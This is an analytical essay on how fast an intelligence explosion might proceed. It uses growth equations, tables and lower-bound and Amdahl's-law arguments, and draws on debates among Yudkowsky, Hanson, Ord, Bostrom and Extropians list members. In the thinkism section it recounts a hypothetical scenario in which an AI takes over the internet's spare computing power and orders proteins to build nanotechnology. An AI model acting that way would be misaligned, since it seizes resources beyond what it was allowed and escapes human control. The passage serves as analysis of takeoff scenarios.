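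By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the middle range as worth stating. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) set out three cases according to how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If each makes possible less than one further improvement of the same size, the result is a "fizzle". If it makes possible slightly more than one, the result is a "combustion", in which growth stays exponential but speeds up as AI does more of the world's work. If it makes possible much more than one, the result is an explosion. Yudkowsky attributed roughly the combustion view to Hanson, who had predicted that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

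### A law of growth

A simple equation shows how narrow the keyhole is. Let I be intelligence, measured as a multiple of its starting level, and let

dI/dt = kI^p

The left side is the speed at which intelligence grows. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the returns exponent p measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further gains. Doubling intelligence makes growth twice as fast if p is 1, four times as fast if p is 2, and about 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5.

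Starting from I = 1, the time needed to reach a level I is

t = (I^(1−p) − 1) / (k(1−p))

except when p is exactly 1, where t = ln(I)/k. When p is greater than 1, I^(1−p) shrinks towards zero as I grows, so the time needed to reach any level, however high, stays below 1/(k(p−1)). That is a finite-time singularity. When p is 1 or less there isn't one.

With k at 0.1 per year, intelligence starts out growing by about 10% a year whatever the exponent. The results are then as follows:

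| p | Years to grow tenfold | Further years to reach a hundredfold | Year of the finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 | 137 | None |
| 0.9 | 26 | 33 | None |
| 1 | 23 | 23 | None |
| 1.1 | 21 | 16 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 4.3 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 | 10 |

Yudkowsky's description fits the last row well. When p is 2, a tenfold gain takes nine years, the next tenfold gain takes eleven months, and all the remaining growth takes about five weeks. But he had claimed in 1998 that any reasonable function gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", and the other rows don't fit that. When p is 0.5, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but growth never stops. A hundredfold gain takes 37 to 58 years for any p from 0.9 to 1.1, so p doesn't have to be exactly 1 for the rise to take decades. The exact value of p greatly affects what happens eventually, but it has much less effect on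 the first hundredfold gain.

The constant k matters at least as much. If k is a hundred times larger, all the times in the table are a hundred times shorter, and even with p at 1 a tenfold gain takes only twelve weeks. If k is a hundred times smaller, a tenfold gain takes 900 years with p at 2, although the curve still ends in a finite-time singularity. Yudkowsky proposed an even steeper law, in which the speed of progress grows exponentially with the level of technology. Hanson replied in 1998 that substantial growth could still take centuries, depending on the constants, and that growth doesn't necessarily explode just because a once-fixed factor can now grow.

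So the coincidence argument depends on which values of k are plausible. With p at 1, a tenfold gain takes between one year and fifty only if k lies between about 0.05 and 2.3. K is unlikely to fall in that range if it could be anything from a millionth to a million, but much more likely to if human researchers, human money and existing factories set the pace at the start, as they probably do. Yudkowsky could still reply that k will jump once machines take over the work, and the equation can't be used to test that claim because it treats k as fixed.

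The philosopher Toby Ord reviews economists' account of what determines p in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought. Doubling the number of researchers working at the same time usually produces less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work. New ideas also become harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which was Hanson's first lesson from history. In a model where AI does the research on a fixed stock of hardware and improves only its own efficiency, p equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how well extra researchers add up (1 if there is no duplication) and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β. Ord calls this model "something of a lower bound", since an AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

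The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so the same run of chess programs improves steadily on the rating scale (p = 0) and exponentially on the more basic one (p = 1). Hanson's complaint that nobody had said what they were measuring therefore applies to the equations too. Ord shows that a finite-time singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some scales reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time between a machine's mistakes becomes infinite when the machine is 100% reliable at its task.

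### Resistance and ceilings

Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, made this point in Hanson's 1998 symposium, writing that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term is a part of an equation that slows growth. Benford's examples of resistance were glitches, failures of power and support, and the hostility of everyone left behind. In *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments*, Nielsen (1998) asked what would happen if a superintelligence could get around all such resistance, or if the interruptions were only temporary.

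The mathematics is on Nielsen's side, at least for weak resistance. Take the growth law with p = 2 and k = 0.1, and subtract a steady loss of 5% a year, so that dI/dt = 0.1I² − 0.05I. The singularity still happens, but in year 14 instead of year 10. To prevent it, the resistance has to grow at least as fast as the thing it resists. One equation that does this is

dI/dt = kI²(1 − I/M)

where M is a ceiling. While I is far below M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost the same as before. As I approaches M, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops.

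Suppose M is 1,000. Intelligence grows tenfold in nine years, as it did without the ceiling, and is within 1% of the ceiling shortly after year ten. There is no singularity in the mathematical sense, but intelligence has risen almost a thousandfold, most of it in a little over a year. If M were 1.5, intelligence would never rise by more than half. Benford was right that some resistance can always remove the infinity, but we can't infer from this how high intelligence rises before it levels off. Ord lists several things that could set the ceiling, including the best possible silicon chips, the best possible neural networks, a shortage of training data, and flaws in the AI that starts the process. These could put the ceiling at very different heights.

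Resistance might also appear only late in the process. In *how shall the singularity take off?*, Spike Jones (2001) asked the Extropians list to try writing equations for the different kinds of Singularity. He suspected that the true growth equation might contain a term nobody knows about, because it has been zero at all the growth rates seen so far. His example was an AI that turns against progress, as some humans have, and tries to halt the development of other AIs. The result might be a soft takeoff, or a series of failed "Spikelets" before the real Singularity.

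His example is speculative, but the general point is sound. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited range can't show whether growth will explode later, because a later change in the curve can offset whatever happened earlier. An unknown term could just as well speed growth up, so this doesn't particularly support a slow takeoff, though it does make one harder to rule out.

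### Generation time

Under the growth law, every gain in intelligence takes effect immediately. In practice, an improved AI has to design its successor, which must then be built, trained and tested before it can help with the next round. Ord argues that the length of each round, the generation time, matters more than the size of the gains in determining whether growth can have a finite-time singularity.

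Suppose each round takes one year and increases the AI's intelligence by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, intelligence rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million after five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but intelligence never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. If the gains took effect continuously instead, so that dI/dt = I², intelligence would become infinite after one year.

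A singularity needs infinitely many rounds of self-improvement in a finite time, so the rounds must get shorter quickly enough for their total length to be finite. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no singularity. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. The gains per round can then be small, even just 1 each time, as long as their sum grows without limit.

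In the old story about computers doing their own research, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose they can't go below one month. The first five doublings then take just under four years, and after that there is one doubling a month. Intelligence grows about 4,000-fold in each following year, so the takeoff is still far from soft, even without a singularity. If the minimum were two years, the doublings would never speed up, and a tenfold gain would take nearly seven years.

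A process can sustain itself and still be slow if part of each round is slow, as the first nuclear reactor shows. In the pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, every 10,000 neutrons led on average to 10,006 in the next generation. As Yudkowsky recounts in his 2013 paper, the pile took two minutes to double its output, which gave Fermi time to watch it and shut it down. It was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. With the same ratio among the prompt neutrons alone, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky tells the story to show the danger of trusting a slow curve without knowing what makes it slow.

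How slow the rounds would be for AI depends on what is being improved. Ord's examples range from seconds, for changes to the software that an AI model runs inside, through months for training a new model, to decades for a new method of making chips. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones move too. He finds it plausible that an explosion would go through four phases:

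1. Growth is exponential at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Intelligence approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A minimum generation time would produce the third phase, which Yudkowsky's keyhole argument gave no reason to expect. This would not require a finely balanced law of returns, only a similar proportional gain from each round of self-improvement. Whether the phase lasts weeks or decades depends on how short the minimum generation time is, which the theory doesn't specify.

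### Scarce and plentiful hardware

The pace may also depend on when human-level AI arrives. Anders Sandberg, a futurist at Oxford, and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute argued in a 2010 talk that an early Singularity would probably be slower than a late one. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If software turns out to be fairly easy, people will build human-level AI as soon as hardware allows. The first such AI will need about as much computing power as its makers can afford, leaving little for running more copies or faster ones. An intelligence explosion could then grow only about as fast as the supply of hardware, at least at the start. If computing power doubles every two years, it will take nearly seven years to grow tenfold.

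If AI software is hard to develop, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find those ideas, there may be enough computing power to run a huge number of copies of the AI at once. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, would allow a very sudden takeoff. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to make a coherent case for a Singularity that is both late and smooth.

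Others on the Extropians list had already made part of this point. Brown (1999), in *RE: Paths to Uploading*, thought a sudden takeoff was a serious possibility only under certain conditions. One was that hardware much faster than the human mind existed before the first AI that could write software as well as people. Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, quoted a message in which Eugene Leitl argued that hardware was improving much faster than programmers' ability to use it, and that this made an explosive arrival more likely.

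The argument's weak point is its assumption that scarce hardware would keep an early Singularity slow. An AI that finds a way to run on a tenth of the computing power can run ten copies of itself on the machines it already has. Sandberg noted that better software often seemed to improve AI more than better hardware did, so this kind of gain is hard to dismiss. But he also thought new algorithms depended on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten. If the same is true of copies of an AI, an early Singularity could stay soft for some time even after the copies multiply.

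## What a lower bound on intelligence or its growth would prove

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not settle how fast an AI would improve itself, because the answer depends on numbers nobody had measured. A lower bound on the rate would avoid much of that problem, because it doesn't require knowing the exact rate.

### The comparison argument

Suppose that intelligence, on some agreed scale, never grows more slowly than 5% a year. Draw the curve for growth at exactly 5%. The true curve starts at the same point and always rises at least as fast in proportion to its height, so it can never drop below the drawn one. In symbols, if

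dI/dt ≥ rI

throughout a period of T years, then

I(T) ≥ I(0)e^(rT)

With r at 0.05, e^(rT) reaches 10 when T is about 46. Intelligence therefore grows at least tenfold in 46 years.

The minimum doesn't have to hold at every moment, because total growth depends only on the average percentage rate over the period. An AI that made no progress for twenty years and then grew at 9% a year for twenty-six would also end up more than ten times as intelligent. This matters because Yudkowsky expected long bottlenecks. A bottleneck rules out steady growth, but only a very long one would pull a 46-year average below 5%.

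The same reasoning works for growth laws like those in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where the rate of improvement depends on present capability. A forecaster can draw a curve that the true one stays above by using a minimum for the returns exponent p, without knowing its exact value. If p is at least 0.5 and the constant k is at least 0.1 per year, a tenfold gain takes at most 43 years, the time it would take with both at their minimums. This limit holds whether or not growth ever becomes explosive.

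How high a lower bound must be depends on the claim it is meant to prove. The reader who challenged Yudkowsky in 2008 thought that a lower bound on the growth curve could be enough to show that a hard takeoff is inevitable. That is correct in principle, but the bound would have to be very high. For a tenfold rise in six months, intelligence has to double about every eight weeks. A lower bound of 5% a year is far too low for that, but it would be enough for a large change within one lifetime. At 1% a year, a tenfold gain could take 230 years, which is too slow even for a soft takeoff.

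The minimum growth rate also has to last. Growth of 5% a year that stops after ten years adds only about 65%. The comparison argument doesn't show that a tenfold gain would transform anything. That depends on the scale, which Hanson complained nobody had specified.

Futurists in the 1990s had no measured minimum of this kind, but they had five good arguments that minds more capable than present human ones are possible. All five set lower bounds on the level intelligence can reach, but not on how fast it grows, since people can take a very long time to build something that is possible.

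### Human minds

The simplest of the five arguments is that human minds exist, so ordinary matter can evidently produce general intelligence and no law of physics forbids it. Yudkowsky used this argument in 1998 when he complained that critics call a technology impossible "despite it having already been implemented in nature".

This shows that human-level intelligence is attainable, but not that anything higher is. In his reply to Max More, Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility that there is nothing much higher. He observed that all humans operate at roughly the same level, which could be a coincidence or could mark a "universal bottleneck" where every kind of mind gets stuck. He admitted that the human level would be a reasonable guess for where AIs would stall.

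He answered that human brains stopped growing for reasons that don't apply to computers. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, by his estimate, and at some point extra neurons weren't worth the energy they needed. A genetic program also wires the brain, without deliberate design, so the human level is where evolution stopped, which may be far below where deliberate design would stop. This argument removes the main reason to expect a limit at exactly our level, though it doesn't prove that much higher intelligence is possible.

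We can't infer from the existence of human minds how soon machines will match them. Evolution is the only process known to have produced human intelligence from scratch, and it was extremely slow. By the figures Yudkowsky used in 2008, the brains of our ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, or one doubling every two million years.

### Faster thought

Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. In 1998 Yudkowsky put the figure at 200 and compared it with processors that run at a gigahertz, or a billion cycles a second, which is five million times faster. If a machine could go through the same steps of thought as a person, but a million times faster, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Vinge's imaginary prisoner thought at this speed.

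But a processor cycle is not equivalent to a neuron firing, because each cycle performs a few small operations while billions of neurons work at the same time. A processor that has to simulate those neurons one after another will be slow even with a fast clock. *The first AI probably won't be very smart* cites an early brain simulation in which one of the largest computers in the world took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. The simulation ran 2,400 times slower than real time, and its network was much smaller than a whole brain.

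To run a whole mind a million times faster, a designer would need enough circuits to do nearly all of its work in parallel. According to *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, highly parallel circuits do more work per cycle and use less energy for it, but they are harder to program, and delays become a bigger problem as the circuits get larger. So we can't assume that one machine could combine the speed of a chip with the parallelism and low energy use of a brain.

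The argument holds despite this objection because a factor of a million leaves so much room for losses. If the trade-offs removed 99.9% of the speed-up, the machine would still think a thousand times faster than a person, doing a year's thinking in under nine hours. The argument gives a lower bound on how fast a human-quality mind could run with enough hardware. It doesn't show when anyone will have that hardware or a mind to run on it.

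### Uploads

Uploading would provide such a mind without anyone having to understand intelligence. Yudkowsky called this the "if all else fails" argument. It was one of eight assumptions he listed in September 1998, and he wrote that arguments for a Singularity usually require only some of them.

About half the list consists of alternative routes to greater intelligence:

- programming an AI on hardware that matches or exceeds the brain
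- enhancing people by neurosurgery or genetic engineering
- connecting a human brain to computer processors
- running a brain, or a community of brains, on faster processors

Only one of these routes has to work. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the routes depend on cheap computing power or a better understanding of the brain, so their chances aren't independent. But it can't be lower than the chance of the most promising route. Refuting one route therefore doesn't refute the lower bound.

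Uploading is a good fallback because it requires little theory. Vinge noted that it sidesteps most impossibility arguments but gives only weak superhumanity, and that even immortality would bring an upload no further than "the compass of the original blueprint". Predicting a mind that becomes quicker but never wiser is a modest claim, so it is easier to defend as a lower bound.

Uploading did badly as a prediction of what would come first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky had not expected uploads to come first. In October 1998 he wrote that even uploading would be possible by 2050 "given a Manhattan Project", and called it ludicrous to imagine that the Singularity would wait that long. The slow progress of uploading does not refute the lower bound on the level of intelligence, because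 that bound never included a date.

### Copies

A mind that runs as software can also be copied. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, while copying a program that does the same work takes only as long as transferring a file. Bostrom (1997) noted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that individual skills can be copied too. If one AI becomes outstanding in some field, others can load its program, or the connection strengths of its neural network, and immediately perform as well. Even Hanson, who doubted much of Vinge's case, accepted in the symposium that such minds would escape the biological limits on how fast people reproduce.

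Copying sets a lower bound on how many minds of a given quality could exist on a given amount of hardware, but it does not improve their quality. Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2008 by pointing out that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees can't do what one human can.

More thought that a few very fast human-level minds would make little difference to the world. If millions of them worked together, he expected "some impressively swift improvements, but not a radical discontinuity", which he called a "Surge, not a Singularity". A surge might well count as a Singularity under Vinge's definition, which doesn't require a discontinuity. But More also thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. Copying alone doesn't rule out a pace of centuries, which would be too slow for even a soft takeoff.

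### How much computing a mind needs

Fast minds, uploads and copies all need hardware, and Bostrom used two estimates of how much. For the higher one, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. The lower estimate came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with computer programs that find edges in images, as the retina does. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave 10^14 operations a second, compared with 10^13 in an earlier version of his calculation.

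A higher estimate of the computing power a mind needs is more useful for setting a lower bound on what machines can do. If a mind needs no more than 10^17 operations a second, a machine with that much computing power is enough, even if a more efficient program could manage with a thousandth as much. Bostrom thought the true requirement could not be much higher than 10^17 but might be much lower. He also considered the possibility that modelling the timing of neurons more finely would require ten times as much computing power, which would delay sufficient hardware by only three to five years because computers were improving so quickly.

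The higher estimate still depends on Bostrom's assumption that simple, standardized elements could replace real neurons without harming the whole network's performance. He called this a good bet, but it was not established. The simulation that took 40 minutes to model one second of activity shows how slow a less simplified or less efficient model can be.

The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Assuming that speed would double every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom forecast that supercomputers would reach 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. They reached these speeds in 2005 and 2018, both within his forecast ranges. But nobody in 2005 knew how to turn the fastest supercomputer into a human-level AI. Moravec had earlier forecast human-level AI by about 2010. By then, supercomputers had long passed the 10^13 operations a second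 he estimated it would need.

Hardware of the right size shows only what the right software could do if someone wrote it. Bostrom himself warned, when writing about the physical limits of computer chips, that even if people want a feasible technology, its feasibility "will still not tell us when it will happen". We can't infer the timing from any of the five arguments either.

### From level to rate

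Intelligence could reach a higher level but do so too slowly to count as even a soft takeoff. In September 1999, members of the Extropians list were discussing news that scientists had made mice more intelligent by altering a gene. Leitl replied that if the technique worked in humans and became common, it would start to have a measurable effect in 25 to 30 years, and that each further step would take two decades. At that pace, each generation would have to be about 2.7 times as intelligent as the one before to match growth of 5% a year. With gains of 10% per generation, a tenfold increase would take nearly five centuries.

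Machines could be slow in the same way. *Why AI may not foom* suggests that an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined might still take decades to double its own intelligence. If each doubling took thirty years, a tenfold gain would take about a century. Such an AI would already be far more capable than any individual person, even though its intelligence grew slowly.

In his later work Bostrom proposed a simple relation between the two:

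rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, restates his argument for a fast takeoff. The argument centres on the "crossover", the point after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do. It assumes that after the crossover, optimization power (the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system) grows faster and faster, while recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve) does not grow much. It concludes that the AI would become superintelligent within minutes to years.

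A lower bound on rate needs less than this. Suppose an AI is improving by 5% a year, and by the time it is ten times as intelligent, the effort going into its improvement has also grown tenfold. If further improvement is no harder than before, the rate is still 5%. If it has become three times as hard, the rate drops to 1.7%. So recalcitrance can rise, as long as effort rises enough to make up for it. In practice, to get from a lower bound on level to one on rate, someone has to show that:

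- people will build the first human-level AI or upload by some particular date
- someone will keep working to improve it
- the hardware or software will keep getting better at some minimum pace
- these improvements will make it substantially more capable

None of the five arguments supplies the date. Each of the other premises is plausible, but each has a weakness.

Atkins (2010) objected in *Hard Takeoff*, a post on the Extropians' successor mailing list, that an AI able to improve itself might not make the effort. People can improve themselves in many ways, she wrote, but very few do, and an AI without autonomy would do what its owners wanted. Michael Anissimov answered by citing the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully.

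The premise doesn't really depend on what the AI wants, because owners who profit from a better AI have a reason to pay for one. Bostrom expected funding to rise as AI neared human level, since each improvement would be worth more. But governments or owners could decide to stop development, and nothing about brains or computers rules that out.

Bostrom argued that even if nobody improved the software of a human-level AI, it would think twice as fast when its processors became twice as fast. If processor speed doubled every 18 months, the AI's speed would grow by about 59% a year, or a thousandfold in fifteen years. This is a lower bound on the growth rate, since any software progress would add to it, and it is much higher than the 5% in the earlier example.

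But it works only as long as processor speeds keep doubling. Bostrom thought Moore's law was a reliable guide to future doublings for only about fifteen years, until roughly 2012. Individual processors also have to become faster, because extra processors can run extra copies of a mind but don't necessarily help one mind finish a chain of thought sooner.

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later studied the brain, objected that exponential growth uses up exponentially growing amounts of resources, and that there are always limits. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes him and responds that the physical limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". That answers the worry that the limits are too low, but growth could still slow long before reaching them if matter, energy or money became hard to obtain.

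The premise about capability has the most evidence against it. *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a short account of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, points out that the number of transistors on a circuit rose 33-millionfold in fifty years, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Alexander Chislenko made the same point in Hanson's 1998 symposium. He wrote that if people can model the mind of a small insect now, a million times the memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects".

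Part of Thorstad's evidence depends on the choice of scale, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Bostrom's argument also starts with an AI that already has human-level software, so extra speed would accelerate a mind already as capable as a person's. Thorstad's evidence is a stronger objection to the view that hardware alone will produce the first human-level AI or improve the quality of its thinking.

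More thinking might also not lead to proportionally more progress. Hanson took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He doubted this because progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and because computers became enormously faster in the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress.

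Hal Finney, a software developer on the list, replied that computers might so far have been too weak to matter. If their total power kept growing, it would exceed that of all human brains within a few decades, and could later be thousands or millions of times greater. If computers also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow by a similar factor. Hanson called this a plausible way to think about growth, but wrote that even if he granted it, the result would be a doubling about every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

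Doubling every two years would be more than fast enough for the lower-bound argument, since it means growing about a thousandfold in twenty years. Hanson did not say that he expected this, and Finney's reasoning depends on software as good as the human kind. Still, their exchange shows that someone testing a hard takeoff and someone looking for a minimum would judge the same number very differently.

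### Yudkowsky's least case

Yudkowsky came close to stating the lower-bound argument in the same discussion. Hanson had criticised Yudkowsky's story in which computers do their own research and doubling times keep shrinking. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had made a similar argument in 1985. Yudkowsky replied that the story was only an illustration, but also "a least-case argument", like the one from uploading. The story left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, so he expected the truth to be more extreme.

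He then asked doubters whether they would agree that in a million or a billion years the world would look to us as if it had gone through a Strong Singularity, "in terms of unknowability, not in terms of speed". Anyone who agreed had accepted his claim about unknowability and was objecting only to the speed. He thought fast minds would answer that objection by doing those years of thinking in much less time. A mind that thinks a million times faster than people would do a million years of thinking in one year, but a billion would still take a thousand.

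A minimal scenario gives a true lower bound only if all its assumptions are cautious. Yudkowsky was cautious in leaving out improvements in the quality of thinking. But he also assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of research, which nothing guarantees, and he admitted that he could not justify continuing the doublings forever. Hanson pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how fast hardware improved. He also doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve the time until the next doubling.

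Damien Sullivan, another list member, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He agreed that machines would take over more of the work, but saw no reason why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". The lower-bound argument requires only exponential growth. A more careful minimum case would therefore drop the assumption that doubling times shrink and assume only that progress continues at its present rate.

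In a 1999 post, Yudkowsky labeled dates of this kind CRNS, for "Current-Rate No-Singularity time", which apparently means the time something would take if progress continued at its current rate. Such a date is the latest possible one only if progress doesn't slow down.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, described an AI with human-level ability that already uses all the computing power it can get and can't make its code more efficient. It might stay at the human level for years, "through two or three additional doublings of power". He was sure it would eventually break through, and guessed at the longest delay: "I think ten years is the upper limit."

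This is the closest he came in these discussions to a lower bound on the rate of progress, since limiting how long a stall can last also limits how slow progress can be. But he didn't derive the ten-year figure from anything, and the limit applies only once a human-level AI exists. He also expected the breakthrough to be a sharp jump, and he used his least case to argue for a Strong Singularity. The argument that a Singularity doesn't need a hard takeoff is therefore a reconstruction from his and other people's reasoning, and it still needs evidence for a minimum rate.

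## How much faster thinking speeds up the rest of the world

Even if intelligence grows at some minimum rate, the lower-bound argument still needs its second step, that this much intelligence would transform the world. But a machine might do a year's thinking in half a minute and then wait five years for the results of a clinical trial. If such waiting makes up most of the time progress takes, very fast minds might change the world only gradually, or not by much.

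### Thinking and waiting

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, called the opposite view "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he accepted that a machine more intelligent than people might exist by 2045, but said that "not much" would happen the next day.

He was responding to a scenario from the Singularity Institute. In it, an AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, and a few hours later it works out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Ordering and delivering the proteins is the slowest step in the scenario.

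Kelly thought this left out most of the work. Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the answer isn't there yet. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Simulations can run faster than nature, but researchers still have to check them against real processes, which don't speed up. He also wrote that physicists a thousand times more intelligent would learn nothing new without a particle collider. That goes too far, since Einstein worked out special relativity in a patent office by rethinking results that other physicists already had.

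Michael Anissimov replied in *Think Twice* (2013) by first asking how much data a mind needs to reach a conclusion. He argued that people often have all the pieces of an invention long before anyone puts them together. The Romans could have built a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. People were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody used them to discover cells until the seventeenth century. A more intelligent mind might find many such combinations in what we already know. People can clearly miss them for centuries, but we can't infer from these examples how many are left, because we recognise a missed combination only after somebody finds it.

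Anissimov then listed four ways to get results from experiments sooner: run them faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose better ones. He described a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. He also guessed that innovation ran three or four times as fast during the Second World War as before it. His list of wartime inventions includes radar and jet aircraft, but engineers had working examples of both before the war began.

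Running many experiments at once doesn't make any one of them shorter. If researchers want to know whether a drug taken at fifty makes people live longer, a thousand trials side by side will take as long as one. Choosing better experiments saves more time. If one scientist needs ten one-year experiments in a row and a better scientist needs only two, the work takes the better scientist two years instead of ten. Anissimov suggested that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

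Protein folding, which the AI in the scenario solved in hours, has since become a real example. In a written debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky noted that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). So a computer can now quickly do what used to require a long experiment. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, which supports Kelly's point about data.

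Kelly (2017) held to this view, listing the idea that superintelligence could solve most of our problems among five assumptions that he thought had no evidence behind them. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, an undated post, he added that persistence and imagination often matter more than intelligence. But the need for persistence is a weak argument against machines, which don't get tired or bored.

He objected mainly to what he called an "instant Singularity". He expected AI to speed up discovery, and he ended the 2008 post by imagining people who look back and realise that the Singularity has already happened, with benefits that differed from what they expected and took a long time to appreciate. The lower-bound argument has a similar conclusion.

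### Amdahl's law

Kelly and Anissimov disagreed about how much of the work consists of waiting, but neither put a number on it. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The formula based on his argument also applies to research. Faster thinking doesn't shorten the waiting, so the overall speedup depends on how much waiting there is.

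Let b be the share of research time that faster thinking can't shorten, and suppose that the rest runs s times faster. Work that used to take one year now takes b + (1 − b)/s years, so research as a whole runs

1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

times faster. If b is 0.1 and s is 10, the answer is 5.3. If s is a million, the answer is 10. The table shows how long it would take to do what is now a century of research.

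| Share that can't be shortened (b) | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 years | 11 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 55 years | 19 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 75 years | 55 years | 50 years | 50 years |

Modest speed-ups give much of the benefit. Thinking ten times faster removes nine tenths of the thinking time, so going on to a million times faster can remove only the remaining tenth. If b is 10%, the tenfold speed-up cuts 81 years from a century of progress, and any further speed-up can cut at most nine more. So as long as b is small, someone who wants a century of progress within a generation has little need for the extreme speeds that Vinge and Yudkowsky discussed.

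A large b limits how much faster thinking can speed up research. With b at 50%, research never runs more than twice as fast, however fast the minds are. Once thinking is very fast, halving b nearly doubles the pace of research, while speeding up the minds further adds almost nothing. The formula also helps explain Hanson's point that much faster computers had done little for progress, since calculation was only a small part of what people needed to do.

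The formula holds b fixed, but Anissimov disputes this in his reply. If choosing experiments better cuts the number that must be done in a row from a thousand to ten, the waiting also falls a hundredfold. If waiting originally took up half the time, the maximum speed-up then rises from twofold to 200-fold. Kelly would doubt that anyone could skip that many experiments, and in biology he may be right.

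The share of time spent waiting also varies between fields. It is close to zero in pure mathematics and high in the study of ageing. Fast minds would make the most progress where there is the least waiting, so they might not first transform the fields where people most want progress, such as medicine.

The formula also doesn't limit how many projects can run at once. Suppose each project needs a year of thinking and nine years of waiting. Faster thinking can't produce the first result in less than nine years, but the same number of thinkers could start many more projects in the meantime. If there were enough laboratories and volunteers, little would change for nine years, and then many results would arrive in quick succession.

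### Hanson's two modes of growth

New technology also has to spread through the economy. Suppose a technology takes ten years to develop and another twenty to come into general use. If research runs 5.3 times faster but adoption takes just as long, the total falls from 30 years to about 22. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for a technology to make the whole economy grow extremely fast, and concluded that the conditions were hard to meet.

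His model is about capital, which includes anything that helps make what people want, from machines to a musician's skill. People use some of their capital to make more capital, and the economy grows faster if they use more of it this way or get a better return on it.

In the familiar slow mode, human impatience limits growth. People prefer to have things sooner, so they invest only if the return is high enough to make up for the wait. When technology improves, they mostly invest a larger share of their capital, and the return hardly rises. In the fast mode, they already invest about as large a share as they can, so better technology raises the return, and growth can become very rapid.

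With Hanson's usual assumption about how people treat risk, his equations give

G = v(d − n) / (i − v)

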